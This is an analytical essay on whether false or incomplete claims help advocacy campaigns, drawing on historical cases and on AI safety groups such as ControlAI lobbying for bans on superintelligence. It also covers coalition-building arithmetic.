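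Diana Griego, a 25-year-old reporter in her first month at the Denver Post, came across figures on missing children while writing about a dentist who implanted coded microdots in children's teeth. Griego wondered whether the microdots were necessary and called the FBI and several private groups, but none of them could back up the numbers, according to Time's *Old-Fashioned Pickax Journalism*. The Denver Post (1985) published the resulting investigation in May, which found that the groups had greatly exaggerated their statistics and that nobody had questioned them. Most of the children had run away or were caught up in custody disputes, according to the Pulitzer Prizes' *1986 Pulitzer Prizes*, which honored the paper. By September, law enforcement officials and leading experts were calling the figures grossly exaggerated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hysteria Inflates Estimates of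 Missing Children* (1985).

A better estimate, from a federal study published in 1990, was that 200 to 300 children were kidnapped in 1988 in the way parents feared most, in which a stranger kept the child overnight, took the child far away, demanded a ransom, intended to keep the child or killed the child. The campaigners' figure of 50,000 was at least 160 times as high. Even under a broader legal definition, which includes cases where someone outside the family forces a child to move a short distance during an assault, the study estimated only 3,200 to 4,600 kidnappings.

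The error did the movement almost no harm. The national center was still operating in 2019, when its spokesman Lowery told the Associated Press (2019) why it had given up milk cartons after about six months. He said that printing was slow and that the cartons mostly reached children at breakfast. "We were scaring kids," he said. He did not mention the discredited statistics. Few legislators would close a service that looks for missing children because strangers had taken 300 of them rather than 50,000. Families suffered most of the harm, because parents spent years fearing strangers when a missing child was far more likely to have run away or to be with the other parent.

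### The Brent Spar

In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused floating oil store, in the deep Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied it on April 30. They sampled the storage tanks by lowering containers down vent pipes, and on June 16 Greenpeace announced that more than 5,500 tonnes of oil remained inside. Shell had reported 100 tonnes at most, according to Hacke's (2023) historical account of the campaign.

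Pictures of the occupation had already appeared across Europe. In Germany, a call to boycott Shell's gas stations won support from all parties, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl opposed the sinking (Deutsche Welle, *Brent Spar Revisited, 10 Years On*, 2005). Shell gave in on June 20, four days after Greenpeace published the false figure.

Shell then hired the Norwegian surveyors Det Norske Veritas (DNV) to make an independent inventory. While corresponding with DNV, Greenpeace realized that its samples might have come from the vent pipes and not from the tanks below. "We didn't take account of the length of the vent pipes," one of its scientists told The Independent. In early September Peter Melchett, who ran Greenpeace in Britain, wrote to the chairman of Shell UK to apologize, the Oil & Gas Journal's *Greenpeace* (1995) reported. In October DNV announced that it had found up to 100 tons of oil,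 almost twice Shell's latest estimate of 53, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Finds Shell Underestimated Oil Threat* (1995). Greenpeace's estimate had been at least 50 times too high.

Greenpeace called this a minor mistake, but Hacke writes that the group lost the trust of supporters and journalists, especially in Britain. The political scientist Grant Jordan judged that Greenpeace's activists "hurt their brand image more badly than they harmed that of Shell."

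The policy survived Greenpeace's error about the oil. The governments of the northeast Atlantic agreed in 1995 to a moratorium on dumping structures like the Brent Spar and made it a ban in 1998, nearly three years after Greenpeace apologized. They could do so because the case for a ban had never depended on the amount of oil. Greenpeace describes the campaign's principle as "The sea is not a dustbin," and it had relied almost entirely on Shell's published figures for the other pollutants on board. People can still argue about whether the ban was wise, but a correct measurement of the oil wouldn't have changed that argument. edie's *Shell questions the environmental and financial costs of dismantling Brent Spar* reports Shell's statement that dismantling the Spar cost twice what the company expected and saved no energy overall.

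The dates also make it unlikely that the false figure won the campaign. It was public for only four days before Shell gave in, and the occupation, the boycott and Kohl's support all had other causes. Greenpeace probably did not need the claim, which damaged its reputation.

### The death toll in Darfur

In November 2006, the American Save Darfur Coalition and Britain's Aegis Trust ran advertisements across the United States and Britain about the Sudanese government's war on rebels and civilians in Darfur. African Arguments' *Deaths in Darfur* quotes the central claim: "After three years, 400,000 innocent men, women and children have been killed."

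It is unclear whether the number changed policy. The UN Security Council authorized a large peacekeeping force for Darfur at the end of July 2007, and that December Congress passed a law protecting American states that sold their investments in companies doing business in Sudan. Activists had pressed for both, but so had many governments and officials, and nobody has shown that the number affected either decision.

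The complaint came from the European Sudanese Public Affairs Council, a group that defended Sudan's government. In August 2007 Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) ruled that the coalition should have presented the figure as opinion, not fact. The ASA said the total was possible but that no reliable information supported it, according to the Sudan Tribune's *Ad campaign's Darfur deaths claim not factual* (2007).

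People soon exaggerated the ruling too. The journalist Sam Dealey wrote in the New York Times, in an article reposted by the Global Policy Forum, that the advertisements had breached standards of truthfulness. Reeves (2007) correctly replied in *How many deaths in Darfur?* that the ASA had found no such thing. One of the campaigners' defenders argued in the Sudan Tribune's *Khartoum apologists-Don't exaggerate; only 200,000 murdered in Darfur* that hardly anyone would have objected if the text had said that up to 400,000 people had died as a result of the violence. That wording corrects the original by adding "up to" and by changing "killed" to "died", which covers people who starved or fell ill after fleeing. Judging by the experiments of van der Bles and colleagues, a numerical range would have reduced trust in the coalition only slightly.

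The coalition accepted the ruling, according to Christian Today's *Watch Your Facts, UK Ad Watchdog Warns Campaigners*. Dealey claimed that the coalition's methods had hampered aid groups in Darfur, discredited American diplomats and made it harder to respond to future crises. If so, some of the harm fell on the people the coalition wanted to protect, but this was one journalist's judgment, and he did not measure these effects. The ruling certainly let allies of a government accused of mass killing say that its accusers had their facts wrong.

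### Congo's minerals

In April 2009 the Enough Project, a Washington group that campaigned against mass atrocities, called on electronics companies to stop using minerals that paid for the war in eastern Congo. These were gold and the ores of tin, tantalum and tungsten, which go into phones and laptops. In a press release for its *Can You Hear Congo Now?* (2009), the group said that minerals sold by rebel groups "serve as a direct cause of widespread sexual violence". A longer paper from the group said more carefully that Congo's mineral wealth "did not spark the conflict" but fueled it. The two statements are compatible, since rebels can pay for a war with something that did not start it. But the public mostly heard a simpler story, summed up in *Western Advocacy Groups and Class Conflict in the Congo*, that armed groups were raping women to get at minerals and that Western shoppers could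 stop them by pressuring electronics companies. Celebrities and sports stars helped spread this story.

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law Congress passed in July 2010, requires companies listed on US stock markets to find out and disclose whether their products contain these minerals from Congo or its neighbors. It set no penalty for using such minerals, but many companies feared bad publicity and stopped buying from the region. President Joseph Kabila banned small-scale mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. Before the ban ended, two large coalitions of electronics companies said they would not buy from smelters that couldn't prove their minerals had not funded the war. A Malaysian smelter that had bought up to 80 percent of eastern Congo's tin then stopped buying there. Seay wrote in a 2012 paper, *What's Wrong with Dodd-Frank 1502?*,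 that the law had put anywhere from tens of thousands to 2 million miners out of work, a range that shows how little was known about the people affected.

The critics were mostly academics who worked in Congo. *Dangerous Tales* (2012), by the political scientist Séverine Autesserre, argued that foreigners had focused on one cause of the violence (minerals), one consequence (rape) and one solution (a stronger state). Autesserre wrote that this story brought Congo attention but distracted from other causes, such as disputes over land and local power, and led to policies that made matters worse. Seay and Autesserre were among the 70 Congolese and foreign signatories of *An Open Letter* (2014). They said that the campaign "fundamentally misunderstands the relationship between minerals and conflict" and that the M23, which had until recently been the strongest rebel group, had never tried to control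 mines. They added that some miners who lost their work had joined militias.

Economists then tested whether the law had reduced violence. They compared areas the law targeted with other parts of eastern Congo, before and after July 2010. Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, used data up to 2012 and found more looting of civilians and more fighting around gold mines. Their explanation is that an armed group in control of a tin mine taxes the miners and so has reason to let them keep working. When the tin trade collapsed, such groups looted civilians or fought over gold, which is much easier to smuggle.

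*More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) repeated the test with more than three times as many mines and data up to 2015. In territories with an average number of gold mines, battles became 44 percent more common after the law passed, looting 51 percent and violence against civilians 28 percent. *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) extended the period to 2022. It found that the law had made violent events 69 percent more likely in targeted areas with an average number of gold mines, and had no measurable effect around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines.

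The Enough Project defended the law throughout. According to a summary by Posner (2011), *Rebuttal to NYT op-ed regarding the Dodd-Frank Conflict Minerals Provision*, one of its consultants wrote in 2011 of "unavoidable economic dislocations" and argued that most miners had been working in slave-like conditions. The Enough Project (2014) and its allies later reported that two-thirds of the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines surveyed in three provinces were free of armed groups. In 2010, UN experts had found soldiers or rebels controlling almost every deposit in two of those provinces. The campaigners also pointed out that the bill that section 1502 grew from had included $20 million for purposes such as helping miners, but they admitted that four years had passed "with almost no support for Congolese miners."

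The Enough Project also found a weakness in its critics' evidence. Their open letter had said that only 8 percent of Congo's conflicts were linked to minerals and attributed the figure to internal UN assessments. The Enough Project replied that no such report was public, so nobody could check how the figure was reached. Stoop and colleagues nevertheless repeated it four years later, in slightly different form.

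The main dispute about the evidence is over when the policy began. The Enough Project (2016) objected that Parker and Vadheim's data stopped in 2012, before the disclosure rule took effect. A 2024 study by Baik and colleagues, which Rockmore and colleagues discuss, counted from 2014, when companies first had to file reports, and found that violence fell around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines but rose around gold mines. Rockmore and colleagues reply that buyers and the Congolese government reacted in 2010, so a study that starts in 2014 compares two periods in which the law was already affecting people. The embargoes support their argument. Campaigners can fairly count fewer armed men at tin mines as a real gain. However, the law was meant to bring peace, and none of these studies found that it reduced violence overall. The US Government Accountability Office's *Conflict Minerals* (2024)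 reached the same conclusion.

Companies were still filing disclosures in 2023. The Enough Project has since closed, and The Sentry, an investigative group, continues its mission, according to a notice on the Enough Project's website. The notice doesn't include a reason for the closure, so the closure can't be counted as a penalty for false claims.

### Comparing the penalties

| Case | Time from claim or first law to exposure | What the campaigners lost | What happened to the policy |
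|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol lessons | About 20 years | Little in Hunt's lifetime, embarrassment afterwards | Stayed in force |
| Missing children | A few years | Almost nothing | Stayed in force |
| Brent Spar | Under three months | Trust, mainly in Britain | Became permanent |
| Darfur | Nine months | A public rebuke | Went ahead |
| Congo's minerals | About three years | Standing among scholars | Stayed in force |

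Exposure did not reverse any of the five policies in the table, which is evidence against the view that lies always backfire. Three of the movements had won before anyone challenged them effectively, and Shell had given in before Greenpeace's error came to light. Legislators rarely reopen a law because someone has found a mistake in the campaign for it.

Admitting an error didn't protect the campaigners either. Greenpeace corrected itself within three months and suffered the most visible loss of trust, while Hunt never gave way and kept her program. Apologizing probably still left Greenpeace better off than waiting would have, because Shell had hired surveyors who were going to publish the true figure anyway.

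The kind of error campaigners made mattered greatly. Greenpeace, Save Darfur and the missing-children groups were wrong, or unjustifiably certain, about the size of a problem. A ban on dumping makes as much sense with 100 tonnes of oil as with 5,500, and a government that has killed 200,000 people still has to be stopped. The Enough Project was wrong about the cause of a problem. Its remedy could work only if cutting mineral income weakened armed groups more than it hurt everyone else. It did not, so the law failed at its purpose and did harm. An accurate count of the dead would not have helped. Campaigners usually check their statistics more carefully than their theory of why a policy will work, because opponents can quickly refute a statistic.

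The Congo case also shows why reputation is a poor safeguard for people far away. Shell could hire surveyors and American parents could read the Denver Post, but a miner in South Kivu could not vote in an American election or cancel a donation to the Enough Project, and few Congolese had any say while Congress was writing the law. In the model of lobbying described earlier, the group weighs what it gains by misleading an office against its own loss of access. Harm to outsiders affects that decision only if the group cares about them or they can punish it.

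These cases don't show that false claims work. Greenpeace probably didn't need its figure, nobody knows whether Save Darfur gained anything from its own, and Congress might have funded a center for missing children even if it had been given accurate numbers. To measure what exaggeration gained, a historian would need to know how each campaign would have gone without it.

The record also includes only the falsehoods that someone discovered. Suppose 100 campaigns each rely on a false claim, critics expose 20 of them, and 15 of those 20 suffer for it. Anyone who studies only the exposed cases will conclude that three-quarters of false claims backfire, when the true share is 15 percent. The best-documented errors, such as Amnesty International's about Kuwait and the UN climate panel's about glaciers, also come from organizations large enough to attract investigators. This biases the record in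 the other direction, making false claims look less damaging, because a large organization can survive a scandal that would end a small one. A three-person group caught by a reporter in its first year may lose its donors without anyone recording what happened to it.

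## Should a movement state its full goal or only what seems achievable?

Greenpeace and the Enough Project got facts wrong, but a campaigner can also mislead people without saying anything false, by asking for a modest law and keeping quiet about a much larger goal. In their October 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran an AI company called Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety field of doing this.

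### Leahy and Alfour's argument

Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Many people who work on AI safety privately think the world should stop trying to build AGI.
2. They believe governments won't agree to stop, and fear that officials will take them less seriously on everything else if they ask.
3. They therefore support weaker measures in public, while taking care never to say anything strictly false.
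4. Listeners assume that this public request is the speaker's real view, and conclude that safety experts see an acceptable way to continue.
5. When someone else calls for a halt, officials answer that even the experts don't want one, so the next person who favors a halt has more reason to stay quiet.

Leahy and Alfour said that letting listeners reach that false conclusion was lying, whatever the speaker's motives. They also thought it was bad strategy, because people who stayed quiet to seem reasonable made their own opinion look unreasonable. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more dangerous. They said people who privately wanted a halt were praising these policies in public.

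The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a similar mechanism in 1978, using riots as an example. Suppose 100 experts all want a halt, but each will say so only after a certain number of others have. One will speak first, another will speak after one other person has, another after two, and so on up to 99. The first speaks, the second follows, and soon all 100 have spoken. But if the second expert decides to wait for two others instead of one, the first speaks and nobody follows. Private opinion is almost identical in the two cases, but a senator would hear from 100 experts in the first and from only one, who would seem eccentric, in the second.

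The weakest part of the argument is the claim that so many insiders wanted a halt. Leahy and Alfour relied on private conversations, which nobody else can check. If most of the people they criticized really favored careful development, then officials had heard those people's real views.

### Replies, and Alfour's answer

Some critics replied that omission is not lying, since many professionals hold information they have promised not to share. One reader mockingly asked Alfour to list the five political opinions most likely to cause trouble with family and employers, implying that Alfour's standard would make withholding them a lie.

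A modest request can also be sincere. Someone may believe a worldwide halt would be best if every government enforced it, but want audits because they think a halt in one country would only move the work elsewhere and audits are the best law Congress could pass this year. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, published a similar view in the same week as the essay. He supported the policies but also told readers that a well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further.

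Other people are unsure what they think. A researcher whose estimate of the danger moves between 10 and 30 percent would be exaggerating if they demanded a halt with complete confidence. Stating a full goal is even harder for organizations, because their staff disagree and may not share an ultimate goal.

Alfour answered by defining lies by their effects, so that people lie when what they communicate predictably leaves others more wrong about the world or about the speaker's beliefs. He allowed exceptions, such as bluffing in games, protecting one's private life and misdirecting a murderer, and reserved the word "liar" for people who lie regularly. But he wanted much higher standards where human survival is at stake.

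Alfour was also suspicious of sincerity. When a newcomer raises a sensible objection to a group's public position, the group has a polished reply because it has heard the objection many times. After enough of these replies, the newcomer sincerely repeats the official view, which outsiders could have predicted from the group's interests. He recommended asking people concrete questions, moving arguments into public, and imposing consequences for evasion.

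The word "predictably" in the definition is a problem, as another reader pointed out. If listeners can predict that a statement will mislead them, they will discount it. If only someone who knows all the facts can predict it, people may lie without being able to know they are lying. The story about newcomers is also too convenient, because it can explain away anyone's disagreement, even from people in Leahy and Alfour's own circle.

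The newspaper test described earlier is a narrower rule that lets campaigners leave a distant goal unmentioned until someone asks. If the director of the Lantern Project thinks all training of large models should stop, they can honestly tell a committee that licensing would reduce the danger, but not that it would make further training safe. Leahy and Alfour's strategic point still holds, because even silence the rule allows can leave officials mistaken about what experts think.

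### The Anti-Saloon League and the word "intoxicating"

The Anti-Saloon League, founded in Ohio in 1893, spent its first two decades on partial measures, helping towns and counties vote out their saloons and then helping states ban liquor. Its name appealed to people who hated saloons but kept wine at home. In 1913 it announced that it wanted a constitutional amendment, making national prohibition an open goal.

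The scope of the ban was less clear. The Eighteenth Amendment, which Congress sent to the states in December 1917, prohibited the manufacture, sale and transport of "intoxicating liquors" without defining them. Some supporters assumed this meant only spirits, and that beer and light wine would stay legal. In October 1919 Congress passed the Volstead Act, which the League's chief lobbyist, Wayne Wheeler, had helped draft. It covered any drink with at least 0.5 percent alcohol, while ordinary beer has about 4 or 5 percent.

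The vagueness may have helped the League a great deal. The House approved the amendment by 282 votes to 128, so it would have failed if nine members had switched sides, and a text that named beer might have lost that many. However, many dry states already had limits as strict as the Volstead Act's, so a member who wondered what the League intended could have looked at the state laws it supported.

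The people who had expected to keep their beer became an important group. In 1922 the magazine *Literary Digest* polled Americans by mail. About 40 percent of those who replied wanted to allow beer and light wine, slightly fewer wanted the law enforced as it stood, and about 20 percent wanted repeal. The League refused to compromise. In the magazine's 1930 poll, support for repeal had doubled to about 40 percent, and support for allowing only beer and light wine had fallen below 30 percent. Respondents selected themselves, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the main opposition group, the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, moved in the same direction. It campaigned for beer and light wine without saloons in the early 1920s and turned to full repeal later in the decade.

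The Volstead Act's strict definition of intoxicating liquor probably enlarged the opposition to Prohibition and closed off a compromise that might have satisfied much of it, but it may not have caused repeal. Repeal needed the support of two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and got it only after the Depression had left governments desperate for jobs and liquor taxes. Norway, a rough comparison, banned spirits and fortified wine after a 1919 referendum but left beer and table wine on sale, and voters still rejected the ban in 1926. Any estimate of how much longer Prohibition would have lasted with legal beer is a guess.

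### A war measure in 1806

The best historical case for tactical restraint comes from the British campaign against the slave trade. Abolitionists in Parliament had asked openly for an end to the trade for well over a decade, and in 1805 they lost again, by 77 votes to 70. James Stephen, a maritime lawyer in their circle, then suggested a narrower bill to stop British merchants from supplying enslaved Africans to the colonies of France and its allies. Britain was at war with France, and the bill would deprive the enemy of labor.

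The Foreign Slave Trade Act of 1806 banned British subjects from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. The attorney general introduced the bill as a war measure, and the abolitionists mostly stayed out of the debate so that fewer members would connect it with their cause. Some defenders of the trade noticed the connection but could not stop the bill. Contemporaries thought the act ended more than half of the British slave trade, though historians dispute the share. In 1807 the Commons voted for full abolition by 283 to 16.

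The abolitionists lied by Alfour's definition, because they wanted members to misunderstand their motives for supporting the bill. But the military argument was true, and the abolitionists' larger aim had been on the public record for years. Members also got the law they voted for, which left no key term to be defined later. The abolitionists had a better excuse than most campaigners, because the people they most needed to mislead were defending the sale of human beings.

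The tactic's gains are harder to judge. Lord Grenville, who became prime minister in February 1806, already favored abolition and might have won the open vote in 1807 without the earlier act. However, that act did leave slave merchants with a smaller business to defend.

### Benefiting from a misunderstanding

In his 1988 paper *Assault Weapons and Accessories in America*, the American gun control campaigner Josh Sugarmann wrote that the press had grown bored with handguns and that assault weapons would give the movement a new topic. These guns are semi-automatic, meaning they fire one bullet per pull of the trigger, but many look like military machine guns. Sugarmann wrote that their menacing looks and the public's confusion of them with machine guns "can only increase the chance of public support for restrictions."

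Sugarmann did not propose telling anyone that these were machine guns, and he published the observation under his own name. Still, a campaigner who knows that supporters have misunderstood the question must decide whether to correct them. Someone who backed a ban believing it covered machine guns, which federal law had tightly controlled since 1934, could fairly complain that nobody had corrected them.

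Congress banned many assault weapons in 1994, partly by listing features such as bayonet mounts and folding stocks. Manufacturers removed some of the features and sold similar guns, and the ban expired in 2004. It is unclear whether confusion helped the ban pass. A gunman with a semi-automatic rifle had killed five children at a school in Stockton, California, in 1989, which gave legislators a reason to support the ban even without any confusion. Gun rights groups still quote Sugarmann's sentence as evidence that the campaign relied on deception.

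### How ControlAI recruits lawmakers

ControlAI, a nonprofit whose founder had worked at Conjecture, talks to lawmakers about extinction from the first meeting. Leticia García Martínez, who runs its work with British parliamentarians, has described the method in detail. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that few of them knew much about AI and that many welcomed the chance to ask basic questions. The process has five steps:

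1. Staff email lawmakers they have never met and keep writing until they get an answer.
2. Two staff members usually give a briefing of about 45 minutes. They show the lawmaker a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads called the risk of extinction a global priority, and let the lawmaker read the list of signatories. They then explain why developers do not fully understand the systems they train.
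3. They ask the lawmaker to sign ControlAI's own statement and to introduce them to colleagues.
4. They encourage supporters to speak publicly.
5. They help supporters with questions, debates and amendments in Parliament.

The first supporters were the hardest to get. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that staffers and MPs who saw a draft of the statement said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction." ControlAI kept the word. The campaign grew steadily from about 10 supporters to between 40 and 50, then faster as supporters began recruiting colleagues. Granovetter's model would predict this if many lawmakers were waiting for others to go first.

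Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and the other 14 were for staff only. About 42 percent of the sample sat in the House of Commons, 35 percent in the House of Lords and 22 percent in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

Later totals come from three other accounts. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, summarized its results up to January 2026 and added some figures for March. *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach?*, which lgonza co-wrote, counted supporters up to May 5. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, had the latest totals as of August.

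| Date | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 70 UK parliamentarians briefed, of whom about 1 in 3 signed | García Martínez |
| January 2026 | Over 110 UK supporters; about 1 in 2 of those briefed signed | Andrea |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers briefed in all countries, and over 90 US congressional offices | Andrea |
| May 2026 | 125 UK supporters, including 93 at Westminster; over 160 meetings | lgonza |
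| August 2026 | Over 125 UK and over 30 Canadian supporters; over 400 lawmakers briefed in four countries | ControlAI |

The published British total barely moved between May and August, though the website may simply have been slow to update it.

The best-known figure is ControlAI's conversion rate of about 48.5 percent, the share of politicians who signed after a meeting among those who did not already support the campaign. It excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting started, so it is lower than the 78 percent found by dividing 125 signatures by 160 meetings. If all 160 meetings had been with new people, a 48.5 percent rate would have produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so must have come without a persuasive meeting. Emails from constituents account for perhaps 5 to 10 of those, by lgonza's estimate.

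### What the figures leave out

The results disprove the prediction that no lawmaker would sign a statement mentioning extinction. They do not show whether candor won more signatures than a softer message would have, because ControlAI did not test one on similar lawmakers. Lawmakers who agree to meet are also probably easier to persuade than those who ignore the emails. The rise from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2 could reflect a better pitch, the reassurance of seeing colleagues' names, or the news. García Martínez also credits the spread of deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

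A fair test would be difficult even for a willing organization. Suppose ControlAI had randomly used the word "extinction" in 80 of its 160 meetings and spoken only of "security risks" in the other 80. With about half of lawmakers signing, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be:

√(0.25/80 + 0.25/80) ≈ 0.079

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. In this experiment, that would require a difference of about 22 percentage points, or 2.8 times the standard error, so it would probably miss a 10-point advantage for either version. Lawmakers also talk to each other, so those in one group would soon hear about the other message.

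lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked its recruitment speed at or near the top. They belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, which they disclosed. Their ranking depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had about 46 MPs after 16 months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won 192 MPs in about five and a half years, which is also 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, though it started with a sympathetic press and majority public support. ControlAI had a small staff and an unfamiliar subject, so its record is still impressive. But none of these comparisons tests whether it helps to state a large goal openly.

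Signing also commits a politician to fairly little. The statement says that experts and company heads have called extinction risk a priority, adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security," and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, but not a ban. Luciana Berger, the peer leading the campaign, told Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that success would include "serious and significant investment" in British AI as well as guardrails. This is compatible with opposing superintelligence, but her priorities are clearly broader than ControlAI's.

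ControlAI is known for candor, but it asked for regulation first and raised its larger demand, a ban on superintelligence, more fully later. García Martínez writes that conversations turned more directly to prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. The goal was already public, since ControlAI had published a plan in 2024 to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Still, a lawmaker who signed the statement without looking further might be surprised by the home page, which calls for prohibition at the top and lists the 125 supporters just below. A casual reader could easily conclude that all of them want a ban.

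### From signatures to bills

Some supporters have gone further than signing. In January 2026, at least one peer urged the government to recognize the extinction threat and keep superintelligence from being developed in Britain (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). The peer who opened another debate that month thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026).

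On March 18, Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. ControlAI had helped to draft the amendment, which would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, such as one that threatened critical infrastructure or large-scale loss of life. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability," according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

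Sobel introduced a bill on September 8 to ban superintelligence outright. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drafted it and that bills from individual members very rarely become law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, but the government refused. The letter is a better measure of commitment than the original statement because it names the ban. ControlAI had 93 supporters at Westminster in May, so even if all the signatories were among them, up to a quarter of its supporters did not sign.

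The second reading of Sobel's bill was scheduled for November 13. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate held six days later as the first in the Commons chamber on the subject, which suggests that Sobel's bill had not been debated there. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told a committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration." Burnham said on November 30 that Britain was at the start of a new conversation about AI, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He cited a letter from the government's own AI Security Institute, so it is hard to credit ControlAI with the change of tone.

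None of this has produced a binding law. ControlAI has concentrated on backbenchers, who hold no government office and control little of the parliamentary timetable. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented their own ban on September 23. Their bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls the "corporate death penalty." Cappelletti wrote that the bill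 was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won the midterms, and one congresswoman promptly renewed the call for a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

The bill's sponsors state their large goal openly, but their definition raises the same problem as the Volstead Act's. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* defines superintelligence to include systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than the word usually implies. Someone could support the bill to stop a machine that outthinks all of humanity, then find that it also bans one that works about as well as a good accountant, engineer and lawyer. Campaigners can avoid this by giving the legal definition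 whenever they ask for support, even though it makes a worse slogan.

### Leicht's case against a mass movement

ControlAI also mobilizes the public. Constituents in Britain and the United States had used its tools to send more than 160,000 messages to lawmakers by January 2026, according to Andrea. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht, 2025) argues that AI safety advocates should avoid mass campaigning altogether.

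Leicht's first reason is that useful requests keep changing. A movement that had campaigned for a pause at the level of GPT-4, or for rules on models above a certain amount of training computation, would now be demanding something unworkable. Experts can quickly drop an outdated proposal, but volunteers who have marched for it may feel betrayed. Volunteers also have no visible measure of progress. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count road deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Leicht expects such a movement to drift towards easier and more popular causes, such as jobs, the environment or hostility to technology companies.

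Leicht also worries about credibility. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and he thinks they did so because the opposition looked like genuine public feeling. If safety groups had organized the calls opposing it, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed them as astroturf. He thinks protesters' mistakes would hurt expert advocates too. Research on other movements suggests that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two groups as clearly separate, but in AI safety they often share funders.

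Part of this argument has held up. A few months later, David Sacks accused billionaires of manufacturing public distrust of AI. But he based this on the funding of existing groups, so safety advocates would probably have faced the accusation even without a mass movement. The point about changing requests is weaker now. Leicht wrote that AI safety had no overarching demand as ambitious as leaving the European Union, but a ban on superintelligence is at least that ambitious. Its supporters can repeat it for years while experts revise the details, whereas a group that asks only for what seems achievable has to explain a new request every legislative session.

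Leicht would prefer several narrow organizations, each representing a group with a specific concern, such as workers or artists. His model is Encode, which combined youth advocacy with support for laws on child sexual abuse material. He thinks such organizations are harder to capture, and that a scandal elsewhere will damage them less if the public does not see them as mainly concerned with AI safety.

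That last advantage is also a risk to honesty. An artists' group that openly seeks copyright protection deceives nobody, and Leicht says these groups should credibly represent their members' convictions. But if a donor who fears extinction started a parents' group and hid that motive, that would be concealed sponsorship, even if the parents believed everything they said about chatbots.

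## How wide can a coalition grow before its members must hide their differences?

The narrow organizations that Leicht recommends would still need one another to pass a law. A parents' group might persuade a few dozen legislators and a musicians' union a few dozen others, but neither could win a majority alone. The main benefit of a broad coalition is votes. A coalition with allies in both parties can also still get meetings after an election changes who runs Congress, as the 2026 midterms did. And opponents find it harder to call a demand partisan when conservatives and socialists both make it.

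Coalition members have to settle on something they can all support, often for contradictory reasons. Each member also comes under pressure to stay silent about what the others believe.

### What three groups can agree on

Imagine a legislature with 100 members and three groups that want laws on AI. One is the imaginary Lantern Project.

| Group | What it wants | Votes it can bring |
|---|---|---|
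| Lantern Project | A license for every large model | 8 |
| Parents' group | No companion chatbots for children | 25 |
| Union | Negotiation before an employer replaces staff with AI | 20 |

Together, the coalition's three members can bring 53 votes, just enough to win. But the only demand all three accept is a law making AI companies publish their safety test results, and each thinks this is much weaker than what it wants.

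Joining can still make sense. Suppose each of three groups values its own law at 100 points and the publication law at 20. Alone, a group has a 2 percent chance of winning its own law, which is worth 2 points on average. Together, they have a 50 percent chance of winning the publication law, which is worth 10. A trade association then offers ten more votes, which would raise the chance to 70 percent, but it will only accept a version that lets companies publish summaries. The three groups value that version at 12 points, so the average would fall to 8.4, and they should turn the association away. Adding a member leaves the coalition worse off when it reduces the law's value by a larger factor than it raises the chance of passing.

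The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that politicians who know how everyone will vote build coalitions just large enough to win, because each extra partner wants a share of the gains. Campaigners rarely know the vote count in advance, so they have good reason to recruit more partners than they need to win.

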